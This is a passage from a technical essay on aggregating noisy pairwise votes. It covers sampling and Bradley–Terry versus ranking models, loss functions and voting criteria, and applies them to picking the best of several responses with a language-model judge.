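With more than about 25 or 30 options, the alternative is sampling. Procaccia and colleagues used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a distribution when only the relative weights are known. A simple version starts from any ranking and repeatedly proposes to swap two neighbours. The program accepts any swap that gains support or leaves it unchanged. It accepts a swap that loses g votes of support with probability 1/r^g, and otherwise keeps the old ranking. In the long run it visits each ranking in proportion to its posterior probability, so the share of time an option spends at the top estimates its probability of being best. It is hard to know how long to run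 the program. Procaccia and colleagues found the most likely winner very hard to estimate when there were many options and voters, and contrasted this with the win count, which takes only addition.

Counting wins has another advantage over all the other methods, which is that it doesn't require a value for p.

### When nobody knows p

The ranking and tournament calculations do need p, which in practice is usually estimated. Estimating it from the same votes gave 0.55 for the 60-voter table. Elkind and Shah object that if this single estimate is wrong, the choice of winner may be wrong too. They propose an "agnostic" rule that returns every option that is the most likely winner at some value of p between one half and 1.

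Computing the agnostic rule's result means finding the values of p at which two options are equally likely to be best. The order of the options can't change between two neighbouring values, so checking one p in each interval is enough. Elkind and Shah proved that this is fast in the tournament model. In the ranking model with a dozen options, one can repeat the exact calculation for p = 0.51, 0.52 and so on, though this could miss a very narrow interval. Checking only the two extremes of p is not enough, because in Monjardet's example with seven voters the agnostic rule returns a, b and c, and b is the most likely winner only when p is between about 0.55 and 0.605.

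The list is usually short. Elkind and Shah simulated 5,000 tables at each of ten noise levels, with five or seven options and five or seven voters. On average, the rule returned fewer than 1.3 options under the ranking model and fewer than 1.2 under the tournament model. At every noise level, it returned just one option more than 80% of the time. So for tables of this size, a user who doesn't know p can usually still find the most likely winner.

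However, even when a list has only one name on it, that option may still be unlikely to be the best. The simulation included noise levels up to the point where votes were pure coin tosses, and the lists were short there too. Knowing p would not have changed the choice in those cases, but it would have shown that the choice was no better than a random pick.

When the list has two or more options, the agnostic rule gives no way to choose among them. A Bayesian would average over p, giving each value a prior weight and updating it with the votes. In the 60-voter example, where the rule returns b and c, equal prior weight on all values from one half to 1 gives c a 46% chance of being best and b 45%. The point estimate of 0.55 had put b slightly ahead, but the average includes higher values of p, where c's lead is large. With differences this small, the choice hardly matters, and measuring p better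 would help more than refining the method. If judges can be tested on pairs with known answers, as GPT-5 was in Landesberg's experiment, p can be measured before the first vote on a new prompt.

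## When the two estimates agree, and what is lost when they do not

In many tables of votes, the most likely winner also heads the most likely ranking. There is a quick check when every pair has the same number of votes. If the option with the highest win count also beats each of the others by a majority, it heads the Kemeny ranking. Under the ranking model, it is also the most likely winner when p is close to one half or above two thirds.

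With three options, passing this check is enough at every p. Suppose x beats y by u votes and z by v votes, and y beats z by t votes, where t can be negative. For three options the pairwise products from the previous section give exact ratios, and they make x more likely than y to be the best if

r^u + r^(u−t) > 1 + r^(−v).

If x has more wins than y, then t is less than 2u + v, so the left side is greater than r^u + r^(−u−v). That sum exceeds the right side by (r^u − 1) × (1 − r^(−u−v)), which is positive. In Condorcet's 60-voter table, c beats a and b by two votes each, so b could have beaten a by up to six votes without overtaking c on wins. But b beat a by 14, so the table fails the check.

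A table that fails needs the full calculation, as does any table with four or more options and p between one half and two thirds. The result also depends on the noise model. Under one widely used model, the two estimates never differ.

### Agreement under the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose every pair of options receives k votes, and option i has a score of s_i and a win count of W_i. Multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all the votes gives the likelihood of a set of scores:

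e^(s_1·W_1 + s_2·W_2 + …) / product over all pairs of (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))^k.

The votes affect only the numerator, and only through the win counts. It makes no difference which opponents an option beat.

Suppose a has more wins than b, and take any set of scores that puts b above a. Swapping their two scores leaves the denominator unchanged, because a and b faced every other option equally often. It multiplies the numerator by e^((s_b − s_a)(W_a − W_b)), which is more than 1. So every set of scores that makes b the best option has a matching set that makes a the best and gives the votes a higher probability. If the prior treats all options alike, a is therefore more likely than b to be the best. The same swap turns any ranking with b above a into a more probable ranking with a above b. The option with the most wins is thus both the most likely winner and the top of the most likely ranking,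 whatever the noise level. Under the ranking model, by contrast, win counts are certain to identify the most likely winner only when votes are very noisy.

The maximum-likelihood scores follow the same order, so a reward model fitted to such votes also ranks responses by win count, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes.

Bradley–Terry is the only model with independent pairs in which win counts contain all the information about the options' strengths. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit Bühlmann and Huber with deriving the model from this property in 1963. Suppose i beat j, j beat k and k beat i. Reversing all three results leaves every win count unchanged, so the two sets of results must be equally probable if the property holds. The odds of i beating k must then equal the odds of i beating j times the odds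 of j beating k, as they do in Bradley–Terry. The ranking model's odds don't multiply this way, because they are r for every pair, however far apart the two options are ranked.

In the 60-voter table, both Bradley–Terry estimates choose b, which has 66 wins to c's 62, although c beats b. The best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for b, 0.04 for c and −0.18 for a. They predict about 35 votes for b over a, 33 for c over a and 31 for b over c; the actual numbers were 37, 31 and 29. The votes are about 1.3 times as probable under these scores as under the ranking model's best fit, the order cba with p at 0.55. A ratio that small is no evidence for either model. Someone with this table has to choose a noise model on other grounds, and that choice matters more than whether to estimate a winner or a ranking.

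### Accuracy that grows with distance

One reason to prefer Bradley–Terry is that judges find it easier to compare a good option with a bad one than to compare two similar ones. Drissi and Truchon built this into Condorcet's model in 2004. In their version, the log-odds of a correct vote, log(p/(1 − p)), are α for neighbours in the true order and rise by β with each further place between the two options. If β is zero, their version is the ranking model. Truchon (2006) proved in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation* that if α equals β, so that the log-odds are proportional to the distance, the most likely ranking is the order of the win counts.

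Truchon's proof swaps two neighbours in a ranking and shows that the log-likelihood changes in proportion to the difference between their win counts. If the counts are equal, both orders are equally likely, and Truchon declares a tie. The result also follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, because evenly spaced scores produce log-odds proportional to distance in the ranking. The likelihood's denominator is then the same for every ranking, and its numerator is largest when options with more wins get higher scores. The exchange argument also shows that the Borda winner is the most likely winner in this model, which Truchon did not set out to prove.

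In the 60-voter table, a small difference in accuracy between pairs is enough to put b on top instead of c. Suppose the log-odds that a voter is right are α for neighbouring options and α + β for the options at the two ends. Every pair has 60 votes, and every ranking has two neighbouring pairs and one pair at the ends, so only the votes that agree with a ranking affect the comparison. They add 99α + 31β to the log-likelihood of cba and 97α + 37β to that of bca, so bca has the higher likelihood when β is more than a third of α. If voters are right 55% of the time about neighbours, they need to be right only about 57% of the time about the options at the two ends.

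Real judges' accuracy varies far more than that from pair to pair. If scores are evenly spaced and accuracy is 60% for adjacent options, it is 69% for options two places apart and 94% for the first and last of eight. Landesberg's measurements for GPT-5 look much more like this pattern than like a constant p.

### Unequal numbers of comparisons

The exchange argument requires a and b to have faced each of the other options equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) includes a proof that Bradley–Terry scores and win counts give the same ranking when every pair has the same number of votes, and a warning that the result may not hold otherwise.

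Suppose A beats C by nine votes to one, B beats A by three to two, and nobody compares B with C. A has won 11 of its 15 votes and B has won three of five, so A is ahead on wins, win rate and wins minus losses. But B has the highest best-fitting score, 0.41 above A's, and A's is 2.2 above C's. A leads on the simpler measures because most of its wins came against C, a weak opponent that B never faced.

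The two estimates can also disagree when some pairs are compared more often than others. Take three options with evenly spaced scores, where a vote between neighbours is right two thirds of the time and a vote between the best and the worst is right 80% of the time. A and B get one vote each against the other, B beats C by two votes to one, and nobody compares A with C. Under a uniform prior, the most likely ranking is ABC, with a probability of 27%, followed by BAC with 24% and BCA with 20%. ABC leads because both results were close, which suggests that B is next to both A and C. But B is the most likely winner, with 43% to A's 37%, because it comes first in both BAC and BCA.

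Under Bradley–Terry, one vote on every pair is enough to avoid these problems. A knockout tournament can still have them, because strong responses get more comparisons than weak ones and face different opponents.

### What happens with many votes

Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that if the ranking model is correct, three estimates all pick the best option, and so agree, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows: the top of the Kemeny ranking, the most likely winner under the ranking model, and the most likely winner under the tournament model. To check this, they generated 10,000 sets of votes from the ranking model, each with five options and 100 voters. In every set, the option with the smallest sum of losing margins, which approximates the tournament model's winner, was the top of the Kemeny ranking.

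With enough votes, the best response almost certainly has a majority over each of the others. The number of votes needed depends mainly on p. With eight responses and p at 0.8, 13 independent votes per pair give the best response a majority over all seven others at least 95% of the time. With p at 0.55, it takes about 600. The number of responses matters much less. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) proved in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* that the number of voters the Kemeny rule needs to recover the full true ranking grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses, and that no other rule needs fewer. This is a good reason to use the Kemeny rule when the goal is the whole ranking.

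If the truth contains cycles, the two estimates based on the ranking model still converge as votes increase. Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed that with many votes, one ranking almost always has more support than all the others combined. But the tournament model's winner can still differ from the top of the Kemeny ranking. With five or more options, there are true relations for which the probability of this does not fall to zero, however many votes there are. In the five-option example from the previous section, no option is truly the best, so the winner depends on chance differences between the margins. More votes make these differences larger in absolute terms, and the two rules combine them differently.

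Adding voters in the same proportions as in Condorcet's table doesn't settle the disagreement between the ranking model and Bradley–Terry either. Bradley–Terry would still give b and the ranking model c. But with 600 voters, a standard goodness-of-fit test would reject both models.

### Which voting rules can be estimates of a winner or a ranking

The results so far start from a noise model and derive a rule. Conitzer and Sandholm instead started from common voting rules and asked whether each is a maximum-likelihood estimator under some noise model. In their setting, each voter submits a complete ranking, and the ballots are independent and identically distributed given the correct outcome, which is either a winner or a ranking. Without the independence requirement, the question is trivial because one can construct a noise model to fit any rule.

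| voting rule | can estimate the winner | can estimate the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| plurality, Borda, veto and other rules that give points for positions | yes | yes |
| single transferable vote | no | yes |
| some hybrids that pick the winner by one rule and order the rest by another | yes | no |
| Bucklin, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | no | no |

Plurality counts first places, and the single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest. Of the rules in the last row, Copeland scores an option by the pairwise majorities it wins and loses, maximin scores it by its worst pairwise comparison, and ranked pairs accepts majorities from the largest down, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Bucklin scores an option by how far down the ballots one must go before a majority of voters have included it.

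Conitzer and Sandholm showed that a rule can estimate the winner by constructing a noise model for it. In their model for Borda, the probability that a ballot puts the best option in a given position halves with each place down. With four options, the probabilities are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The product of these probabilities over all the ballots is proportional to 2 raised to the option's Borda score, so the option with the highest score is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the best one. They used a different noise model to show that Borda can estimate the ranking, so the "yes" in both columns doesn't prove that the two estimates agree under any single model, as they do under Bradley–Terry.

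A simple test can rule out a noise model for a voting rule. If the rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator and gives the same outcome for two groups of voters, that outcome has the highest likelihood in each group. The likelihood for the combined ballots is the product of the two, so the same outcome must win again. The single transferable vote fails this test for winners. Suppose three voters in a group of 13 rank the options cab, four rank them abc and six rank them bac. Option c is eliminated first, its three votes pass to a, and a wins by seven to six. A second group has the same ballots with b and c exchanged, so a wins there too. When the groups vote together, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so a is eliminated first.

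The most likely winner under the ranking model fails the same test, because two groups that each favour b can favour c when they are pooled, as the previous section showed. This winner can't be a maximum-likelihood winner in Conitzer and Sandholm's sense, because fixing only the winner doesn't make the votes independent. All voters are still judging the same unknown order of the other options, so one voter's opinion of a and c is evidence about the next voter's.

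### How much the wrong estimate costs

For a single table, the loss from choosing the wrong option is the difference between two posterior probabilities. In the 60-voter table, choosing c because it tops the most likely ranking loses seven percentage points at p = 0.52 and three at p = 0.55. Choosing b by win count loses 22 points at p = 0.6.

The average loss over all possible tables is smaller, because the two estimates usually agree. With three options, five votes per pair and p at 0.55, the most likely winner is the best option only about 0.4 percentage points more often than the top option in the most likely ranking is. Most of that gain comes from tables in which two rankings tie for most likely and a coin toss decides between them.

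The loss is larger with more options. Procaccia and colleagues simulated ten options and ten voters, with 10,000 runs for each result. When voters submitted complete rankings and p was 0.55, picking by win count found the best option more often than the top of the Kemeny ranking, plurality, Copeland or maximin, by what they describe as a large margin. The win count was also significantly better than the alternatives when the votes were independent comparisons. They saw the same pattern with 20 options, 100 voters and p = 0.505. With complete rankings and p = 0.6, the win count led by less, and most methods did very well.

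For independent comparisons, a normal approximation suggests that the win count finds the best of ten options about 28% of the time at p = 0.55 and 45% at p = 0.6, compared with 10% for a random pick. Even a nearly optimal method usually misses the best option at these noise levels, so better judges or more votes would help much more than a better way of counting.

These simulations also draw their votes from the noise model that the theory assumes, which favours the methods derived from that model. The results differ when the votes come from people.

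### An experiment with paid workers

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, ten cents for each set of four items they ranked. Workers ranked sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them in one task, and pictures by the number of dots in the other. The correct order was known in both tasks, and the experimenters raised the difficulty by making the puzzles longer or the numbers of dots more similar. They collected 3,200 rankings for each task across four levels of difficulty, then applied the voting rules to random groups of ten voters.

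Voting rules can be scored on both the winner and the ranking. A rule makes a first-place mistake if it fails to put the best option first, and its ranking mistakes are the pairs it puts in the wrong order. In simulations with four options and ten voters, Borda did best or nearly best on both measures, and plurality was the worst at finding the winner.

With real voters, Borda was consistently among the rules that misidentified the best item most often, and at several points the difference was statistically significant. Plurality was never the worst. For complete rankings, the results were closer to the theory: plurality and maximin made clearly more mistakes than Borda and Kemeny, which did about equally well. The pattern appeared in both tasks, although the significance tests may overstate the evidence because the groups of ten voters came from only 40 sets of items at each level, with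 about 20 voters per set.

Mao and colleagues expected the puzzle results to differ from the simulations, because some workers put in far more effort than others, and a few wrote code to solve the puzzles. The dot results surprised the researchers more, since extra effort helps little in that task. A possible explanation is that people take more care over their first choice than over the lower places. Borda counts those less careful judgments in full, while plurality ignores them.

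This result weakens the advice that Procaccia and colleagues had given a year earlier, that EteRNA should switch to Borda to find its single best design. It doesn't show that plurality would be better for pairwise votes, because pairwise votes don't record anyone's first choice. Plurality would require showing each judge all the responses together and asking which is best.

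## Deciding what counts as a good pick

Mao and colleagues scored each voting rule in their experiment twice, once on the winner and once on the full ranking. Borda did badly on one measure and well on the other. Anyone choosing a rule therefore has to decide first which mistakes matter and how much, and can express that decision in numbers with a loss function.

### Noise model, decisions and loss

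Azari Soufiani and colleagues add two parts to the noise model. The decision space lists what the chooser may output, such as a ranking or a single option, and the loss function gives the cost of each decision under each truth. Given a prior, the expected loss of a decision d is

expected loss of d = sum over every possible truth t of P(t given the votes) × loss(t, d),

and the best decision is the one with the smallest expected loss.

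The most likely ranking and the most likely winner are both best decisions in this sense, but for different losses. If the output is a ranking, and the loss is 0 when it is exactly right and 1 otherwise, the expected loss is one minus the ranking's posterior probability, so the most likely ranking is best. If the output is a single option, and the loss is 0 when that option is truly the best and 1 otherwise, the most likely winner is best. In the 60-voter table at p = 0.52, the ranking cba has an expected loss of 71% under the first loss, the lowest of the six rankings. Under the second loss, b has an expected loss of 54% and c has 61%, so choosing c because it heads cba is worse than choosing b when the output is a single option.

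These calculations use a uniform prior, which a sceptic may not accept. In *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules*, Xia defends choosing the most likely winner with an argument that doesn't depend on that prior being right. Under the ranking model, relabelling the options can turn any true order into any other, so this rule has the same error rate for every true order if ties are broken at random. A rule with a lower worst-case error rate would therefore have a lower average error rate too, but no rule can, because choosing the most likely winner minimises the average. Xia says the result also covers the tournament model, but the proof doesn't apply there because relabelling can't turn an order into a cycle.

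### A loss function for Olympic figure skating

The all-or-nothing loss on rankings is hard to defend when people will use the whole ranking. Gordon and Truchon (2007), in *Social Choice, Optimal Inference and Figure Skating*, point out that with ten competitors, this loss treats swapping the last two as just as bad as reversing the entire order. They wanted to rank the skaters at the 1994 and 2002 Winter Olympics, so they needed a better loss function.

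Medals made the top places the priority, but the lower places mattered too. A skater's funding and invitations can depend on them, as can the number of skaters a country may send to later competitions and its right to nominate judges. Gordon and Truchon therefore looked at each skater in turn, counted the truly worse skaters whom the ranking placed higher, and gave these errors more weight when the wronged skater was truly near the top. In their general formula, with m skaters, the loss is

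sum over skaters of (number of worse skaters placed higher)^η × (m − true rank + 1)^θ.

The exponent η controls how fast the loss grows with the number of worse skaters placed above a better one, and θ controls how much more the top places count. With η = 1 and θ = 0, the loss is the number of pairs in the wrong order. Gordon and Truchon preferred to set both to 1. With four skaters, swapping the top two then produces 20% of the loss from reversing the whole order, swapping the middle two produces 15%, and swapping the bottom two produces 10%. They did not claim that these values would suit other problems.

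In their noise model, judges were more accurate when two skaters were further apart in the true order, and they could favour skaters from their own country. For the 1994 long program for pairs, they estimated that a neutral judge ordered two neighbouring skaters correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a judge with a national bias towards the weaker skater.

In all 12 competitions, the ranking with the lowest estimated loss had the same top three as the official ranking. The loss functions that Gordon and Truchon considered plausible also gave broadly similar rankings, so the choice of loss function made little difference to the medals, although it might have in a closer contest.

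The results for the lower places are less reliable. In the men's short program in 2002, the supposedly optimal ranking put the officially 12th-placed skater last, in 28th. Gordon and Truchon estimated that the official ranking had an expected loss 8% lower than this supposedly optimal one. A well-chosen loss function is of limited use if the search for the best decision is poor, and they had searched only the rankings that a sampling program visited in 5,000 steps. In half of the competitions, at least one standard voting rule did better than the best ranking they found.

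### Average position

For a single pick, choosing the most likely winner minimizes a loss that is also all-or-nothing, since it treats the second-best option and the worst as equally bad. A milder loss, which Xia calls the Borda loss, counts how many options are truly better than the pick. Its expected value is the pick's average position in the true order minus one, so the option with the best average position minimizes it.

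The definition of a good pick changes the answer in the 60-voter table at p = 0.57. There are six possible rankings, and an option's chance of being in a given place is the total posterior probability of the rankings that put it there.

| | best | second | last | average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 46.3% | 52.1% | 1.6% | 1.55 |
| c | 52.8% | 30.1% | 17.1% | 1.64 |
| a | 0.9% | 17.8% | 81.3% | 2.80 |

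Option c is the most likely to be best, but b has the better average position. The voters preferred c to a by only two votes, so c could well be the worst of the three, while b is almost certainly better than a. The most likely winner changes from b to c at p ≈ 0.556, but the option with the best average position doesn't change until p ≈ 0.584. Between those two values, the choice depends on whether the aim is to maximize the chance of picking the best option or to get the best average position.

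Using average position also assumes that the second-best response is worth exactly halfway between the best and the worst. Suppose instead that the best response is worth 1, the worst 0 and the second-best v. At p = 0.57, b is the better pick if v is above about 0.30. A user should get b if they would be nearly as happy with the second-best response as with the best, and c if only the best response is useful to them.

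Under the tournament model, an option's average position is as easy to compute as its chance of being best. Xia showed that the calculation adds the option's pairwise chances instead of multiplying them. The option with the largest sum is the one with the highest win count when votes are very noisy, and the one that wins the most pairwise majorities, counting a tie as half a win, when votes are very reliable. With only one vote on each pair, the sum and the product are both largest for the option with the highest win count at every p.

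### Expected quality

A response's position in a ranking doesn't show how much better or worse it is than the others. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being better than another by one point and a 10% chance of being worse by 20 points. The first response is more likely to be best and has the better average position, but it is 1.1 points worse on average.

With three responses, the one most likely to be best can have the lowest expected quality. Suppose that, after the votes, the quality of response A has a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. B and C each have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the three are independent. A is the best with probability 0.42, and B and C with probability 0.29 each. A has the highest chance of being best because its quality is more uncertain. It is also the worst of the three with probability 0.49, and its average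 position is 2.08, which is worse than the 1.96 for B and C.

Maximising expected quality also minimises expected regret, the average gap in quality between the best available response and the one selected. The quality of the best available response doesn't depend on which one the system selects, so only a better pick can reduce the gap. In this example, expected regret is about 0.52 for A and 0.42 for B or C.

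Expected quality requires a scale on which differences are meaningful, and the ranking model has no such scale. Bradley–Terry scores do have a scale, but it measures how consistently judges prefer one response to another. If nearly every judge preferred a response because it had one fewer spelling mistake, it would score much higher, even though the user would gain very little.

Asking judges for ratings gets closer to the aim. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, showed that choosing the option with the highest average rating maximises expected quality under a wide range of noise models. The ratings can be biased, very noisy and coarse, such as marks from 1 to 10 or yes/no answers. The main requirement is that a higher total rating always means a higher expected quality. Pivato also assumes that every option looks the same beforehand and gets the same number of ratings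 with the same kind of error.

The requirement can fail when some options have more ratings than others. A single rating of 9 may be luck, while ten ratings that average 8.5 are much stronger evidence. The usual remedy is to move each average towards the overall mean, and further when it rests on fewer ratings.

### Which aim suits a response shown to a user

If every response is either right or wrong, as with most mathematics problems, a response's expected quality is its chance of being right. Asking which response is best makes less sense here, because several may be right. Pivato uses the same two-level model for choices where any competent candidate or working solution will do.

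For an ordinary request, such as a summary or a letter, a slightly worse response is nearly as useful as the best one, so expected quality is the natural thing to maximize. If the judges have only compared pairs and the size of the differences is unknown, average position in the ranking is a reasonable substitute, because it still distinguishes a response just below the best from the worst one.

When a bad pick can do serious harm, expected quality may penalize it too little. Suppose that, in the example with A, B and C, a quality below zero means a harmful error, such as a wrong drug dose or a command that deletes the user's files. A has a 31% chance of such an error, and B has about a 0.1% chance. If we assign a large extra loss to these errors, the case against A is much stronger than the 0.1 difference in their means suggests.

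In other tasks, only an outstanding result has any value, such as an entry to a contest with a single prize. If the entry needs a quality above 1 to win, A succeeds 31% of the time and B only 2%, so A is the right pick despite its lower mean. Similarly, choosing the most likely winner is sensible when the best option earns everything and the others earn nothing. More generally, Pivato recommends describing the problem first and then deriving the estimator, instead of starting from a familiar voting rule and looking for assumptions that justify it.

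### Shortlists for a later check

Often the first choice needn't be final. A cheap judge can select a few candidates for a person, a test suite or a laboratory to examine more carefully. In EteRNA, the RNA-design game, players named up to k favourite designs, and the k designs with the most mentions went to the laboratory. Procaccia and colleagues saw a flaw in this way of voting: designs that got early votes became more visible and so collected still more. They also asked what the shortlist should achieve, and distinguished three objectives:

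- contain the best option, as EteRNA needs, because the laboratory will find it if it is on the list
- match the true top k in any order, for example when hiring k workers for the same job
- match the true top k in the right order, as in a page of search results

For the first objective, the best shortlist is the k options with the highest individual chances of being best. Only one option can be best, so the chance that the shortlist includes it is the sum of those k chances.

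A response that would be a poor final pick can therefore belong on a shortlist. If the shortlist holds two of the three responses A, B and C, the pair A and B contains the best response with probability 0.71, and the pair B and C with probability 0.58. If the later check reliably finds the better of the two, the expected quality of the final output is 0.96 with A and B, and 0.71 with B and C. The check removes most of the risk of including A and keeps the chance that it is excellent. If the check were no better than a coin toss, A and B would average 0.55, slightly less than the 0.6 for B and C.

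The second objective gives a different answer for the same three responses. B and C are the true top two whenever A is the worst, which has probability 0.49. The probability that A and B are the true top two is 0.25.

This conflict disappears under the ranking model when votes are very noisy. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, apart from ties, the k options with the highest win counts are then the best choice for both objectives. In their simulations of shortlists of one to five options, choosing the k options with the highest win counts did better than taking the first k places of the Kemeny ranking.

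For the third objective, they found a series of rules that connects Borda with Kemeny. An ordered list's score is the sum of its members' win counts, minus the number of votes between members that contradict the list's order. When votes are very noisy, the list with the highest score is the most likely to match the true top k in order. With k = 1 there is nothing to subtract, so the rule picks the Borda winner. With all m options on the list, the total win count is the same for every order, so the order that contradicts the fewest votes, which is the Kemeny ranking, scores highest.

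Monjardet's example with seven voters shows how much the length of the list can matter.

| places on the list | best ordered list | score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 13 |
| 2 | b, a | 23 |
| 3 | c, b, a | 28 |
| 4 | c, b, a, d | 28 |

With the same votes, a different option comes first when the list grows from one place to two, and again when it grows from two to three. Votes between two options off the list don't affect the list's score. With one place, the five voters who prefer b to a count only as wins that a didn't get, but with two places they also determine the order of a and b. A person who asks for the top three and uses only the first gets c, although asking for a single option would have produced a.

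### The objection from voting theory

Choosing the most likely winner can violate two standard requirements for voting rules. The Condorcet criterion requires a rule to choose the option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one. The majority criterion requires it to choose any option that more than half of the voters rank first. The top of the Kemeny ranking always satisfies both, but the most likely winner fails both in the unfavourable case from Azari Soufiani and colleagues.

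In a smaller example, six of ten voters rank three options cba and the other four rank them bac. If p is 0.54, b has a 46% chance of being best and c has a 44% chance, even though six voters put c first. But votes this consistent suggest that p is about 0.7, and at that accuracy c is much more likely than b to be best.

For a given number of options, Xia found exactly how accurate voters must be for the most likely winner always to satisfy the Condorcet criterion. With m options and q = (1 − p)/p, the condition is

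q + q² + … + q^(m−1) ≤ 1.

This requires p to be at least 0.618 for three options, 0.648 for four and 0.666 for eight. The earlier section's limit of two thirds is enough for any number of options. Aiming for the best average position violates the criterion more easily. Under the tournament model, it is guaranteed to satisfy the criterion only if p is at least (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of options. For eight options, that is 0.875.

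A stricter version of the criterion requires a rule to return exactly the options that lose to no other, whenever such options exist. Xia proved that no rule that minimises expected loss can meet this requirement, whatever the noise model and the loss function. To meet it, such a rule would have to give any two tied options the same expected loss. But a can tie with b, and b with c, while a beats c. All three would then have the same expected loss, so the rule could not return a and reject c, as the criterion requires.

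The reply to the objection is that these criteria serve purposes other than accuracy. If most citizens prefer c to b but b wins the election, that majority has a grievance even if b would govern better. A language model's votes on two draft answers are more like readings from an instrument. The model has no right to have the answer it voted for shown, and the user wants the better answer. A criterion that sometimes requires choosing the answer less likely to be best therefore reduces accuracy for no obvious benefit.

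The Condorcet criterion suits some noise models better than others. Under Bradley–Terry with equal numbers of votes, for example, the option most likely to be best is the Borda winner, even when another option beats it by a majority. This weakens the case for using the criterion as a safeguard when nobody trusts the noise model, although one could still defend it because applying it requires neither p nor a loss function. There is also no agreed rule to use instead, since *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that social choice theorists have reached no consensus on the best one.

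The objection is stronger when the votes express what people want. Azari Soufiani and colleagues give the example of friends who want both a good restaurant and a fair way of voting on it. RoboVote, a free website for group decisions, asks users to distinguish matters of taste from questions that have a true order. *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) explains that the site returns the most likely best option when there is a true order, for example when a group predicts which stock will rise the most. For matters of taste, it looks for a choice with a high total value to the voters, although their rankings don't reveal how strongly they feel.

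One measure used for matters of taste is a different kind of regret. Each voter divides one unit of value among the options in any way that fits the voter's ranking. A pick's regret is the most by which another option's average value could exceed its own. In the example with ten voters, c has a regret of 0.4 because the four voters who rank b first might give b all their value. The regret of b is 0.6 because the six who rank c first might give c all of theirs. By this measure, c is the better choice for ten friends choosing a restaurant, but if the ten are judges with an accuracy of 0.54 looking for a true best option, b is slightly more likely to be right.

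## Choosing the best of n responses with an unreliable judge

Each comparison by a language-model judge costs money and takes time, so anyone using such a judge to select responses needs a plan for which pairs to compare and how often, as well as a rule for counting votes. Suppose the judge compares two responses at a time, and the aim is to pick the single best response as often as possible.

### All pairs, knockout and running champion

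In an all-pairs comparison, the judge compares every response with every other, and the response with the most wins is the output. A knockout tournament pairs the responses at random, drops the losers and repeats until one is left. In the running-champion method, the judge compares the current champion with each new response in turn, and the winner becomes the champion for the next comparison. For n responses, all-pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, and the other two methods take n − 1 each.

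The all-pairs method selects the Borda winner, which is the most likely winner when votes are very noisy and, under the Bradley–Terry model, at any noise level. It also produces a complete table of votes, so one can calculate the most likely winner under another noise model without asking the judge for more votes.

A knockout and a running champion are both closer to choosing the top of the most likely ranking (the Kemeny ranking). A Condorcet winner beats every other response, so both plans return it, and it also heads the Kemeny ranking. If Condorcet's 60 voters decided each match by majority, both plans would always return c, while counting wins would give b. When there is no Condorcet winner, the result depends on the draw.

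A running champion also uses its votes poorly. Suppose that among 16 responses, A wins 14 matches in a row and then loses to Z, which arrives last. The plan outputs Z. Under the ranking model with p = 0.8, A is 2.8 times as likely as Z to be the best, because A's 14 wins are much stronger evidence than Z's single win.

All three plans are in use. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, compare a running champion with the other responses in random order. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a knockout for finding the best response and comparing all pairs when every response needs a rating. The plans also differ in waiting time, since the judge can compare all pairs at once, while a knockout among 16 responses takes four rounds and a running champion takes 15. *Mid-Harness* (2026), a system that chooses actions for agents working in a computer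 terminal, compares all six pairs of four candidates in one parallel step.

### Sixteen responses and an accuracy of 0.8

Take 16 responses with a true order, and a judge who is right 80% of the time on every pair, independently each time.

| plan | comparisons | chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| running champion, random order | 15 | 24% |
| knockout, one vote per match | 15 | 41% |
| all pairs, most wins | 120 | 44% |
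| knockout, best of three votes per match | at most 45 | 64% |
| knockout, each match until one response leads by two votes | 44 on average | 78% |

In a knockout among 16 responses, the best one has to win four matches, so its chance of being chosen is 0.8^4, or about 41%. With a running champion, its chance depends on when it enters. The chance is 80% if it enters last, because it needs only one win, and falls to 3.5% if it enters first and needs 15 wins in a row. The average over all 16 places is 24%.

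The all-pairs figure is an approximate calculation. The best response wins 12 of its 15 comparisons on average, the second-best wins 11.4 and the third-best 10.8. The standard deviation is about 1.5 wins, so another response often finishes first by chance. Ben-Naim and Hengartner studied this model for sports leagues in *How to Choose a Champion* and found that after one round of all pairs among N teams, roughly the top √N are still in contention, which is about four for 16 responses.

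Comparing all pairs therefore takes eight times as many comparisons as a knockout and finds the best response only slightly more often, but its mistakes are milder. By the same approximation, its pick has an average position of about 2.2 in the true order, compared with 2.75 for the knockout, and comes from the bottom half about 0.2% of the time, compared with 4%. Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012), in *Randomness in Competitions*, describe knockouts as efficient but unfair because the weakest team's chance of winning falls much more slowly with the number of teams than it does in a league. Someone who cares about average position, or about avoiding a bad response, benefits more from the extra comparisons than the table shows.

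Repeating votes in a knockout is a better use of the budget. The majority of three votes is right with probability 0.896, so the best response wins all four rounds with probability 0.896^4, or about 0.64. Continuing each match until one response leads by two votes improves on this, because the better response then wins the match with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, after an average of 2.9 votes. Matches end after two votes if those votes agree, which leaves more votes for matches where the judge's verdicts conflict.

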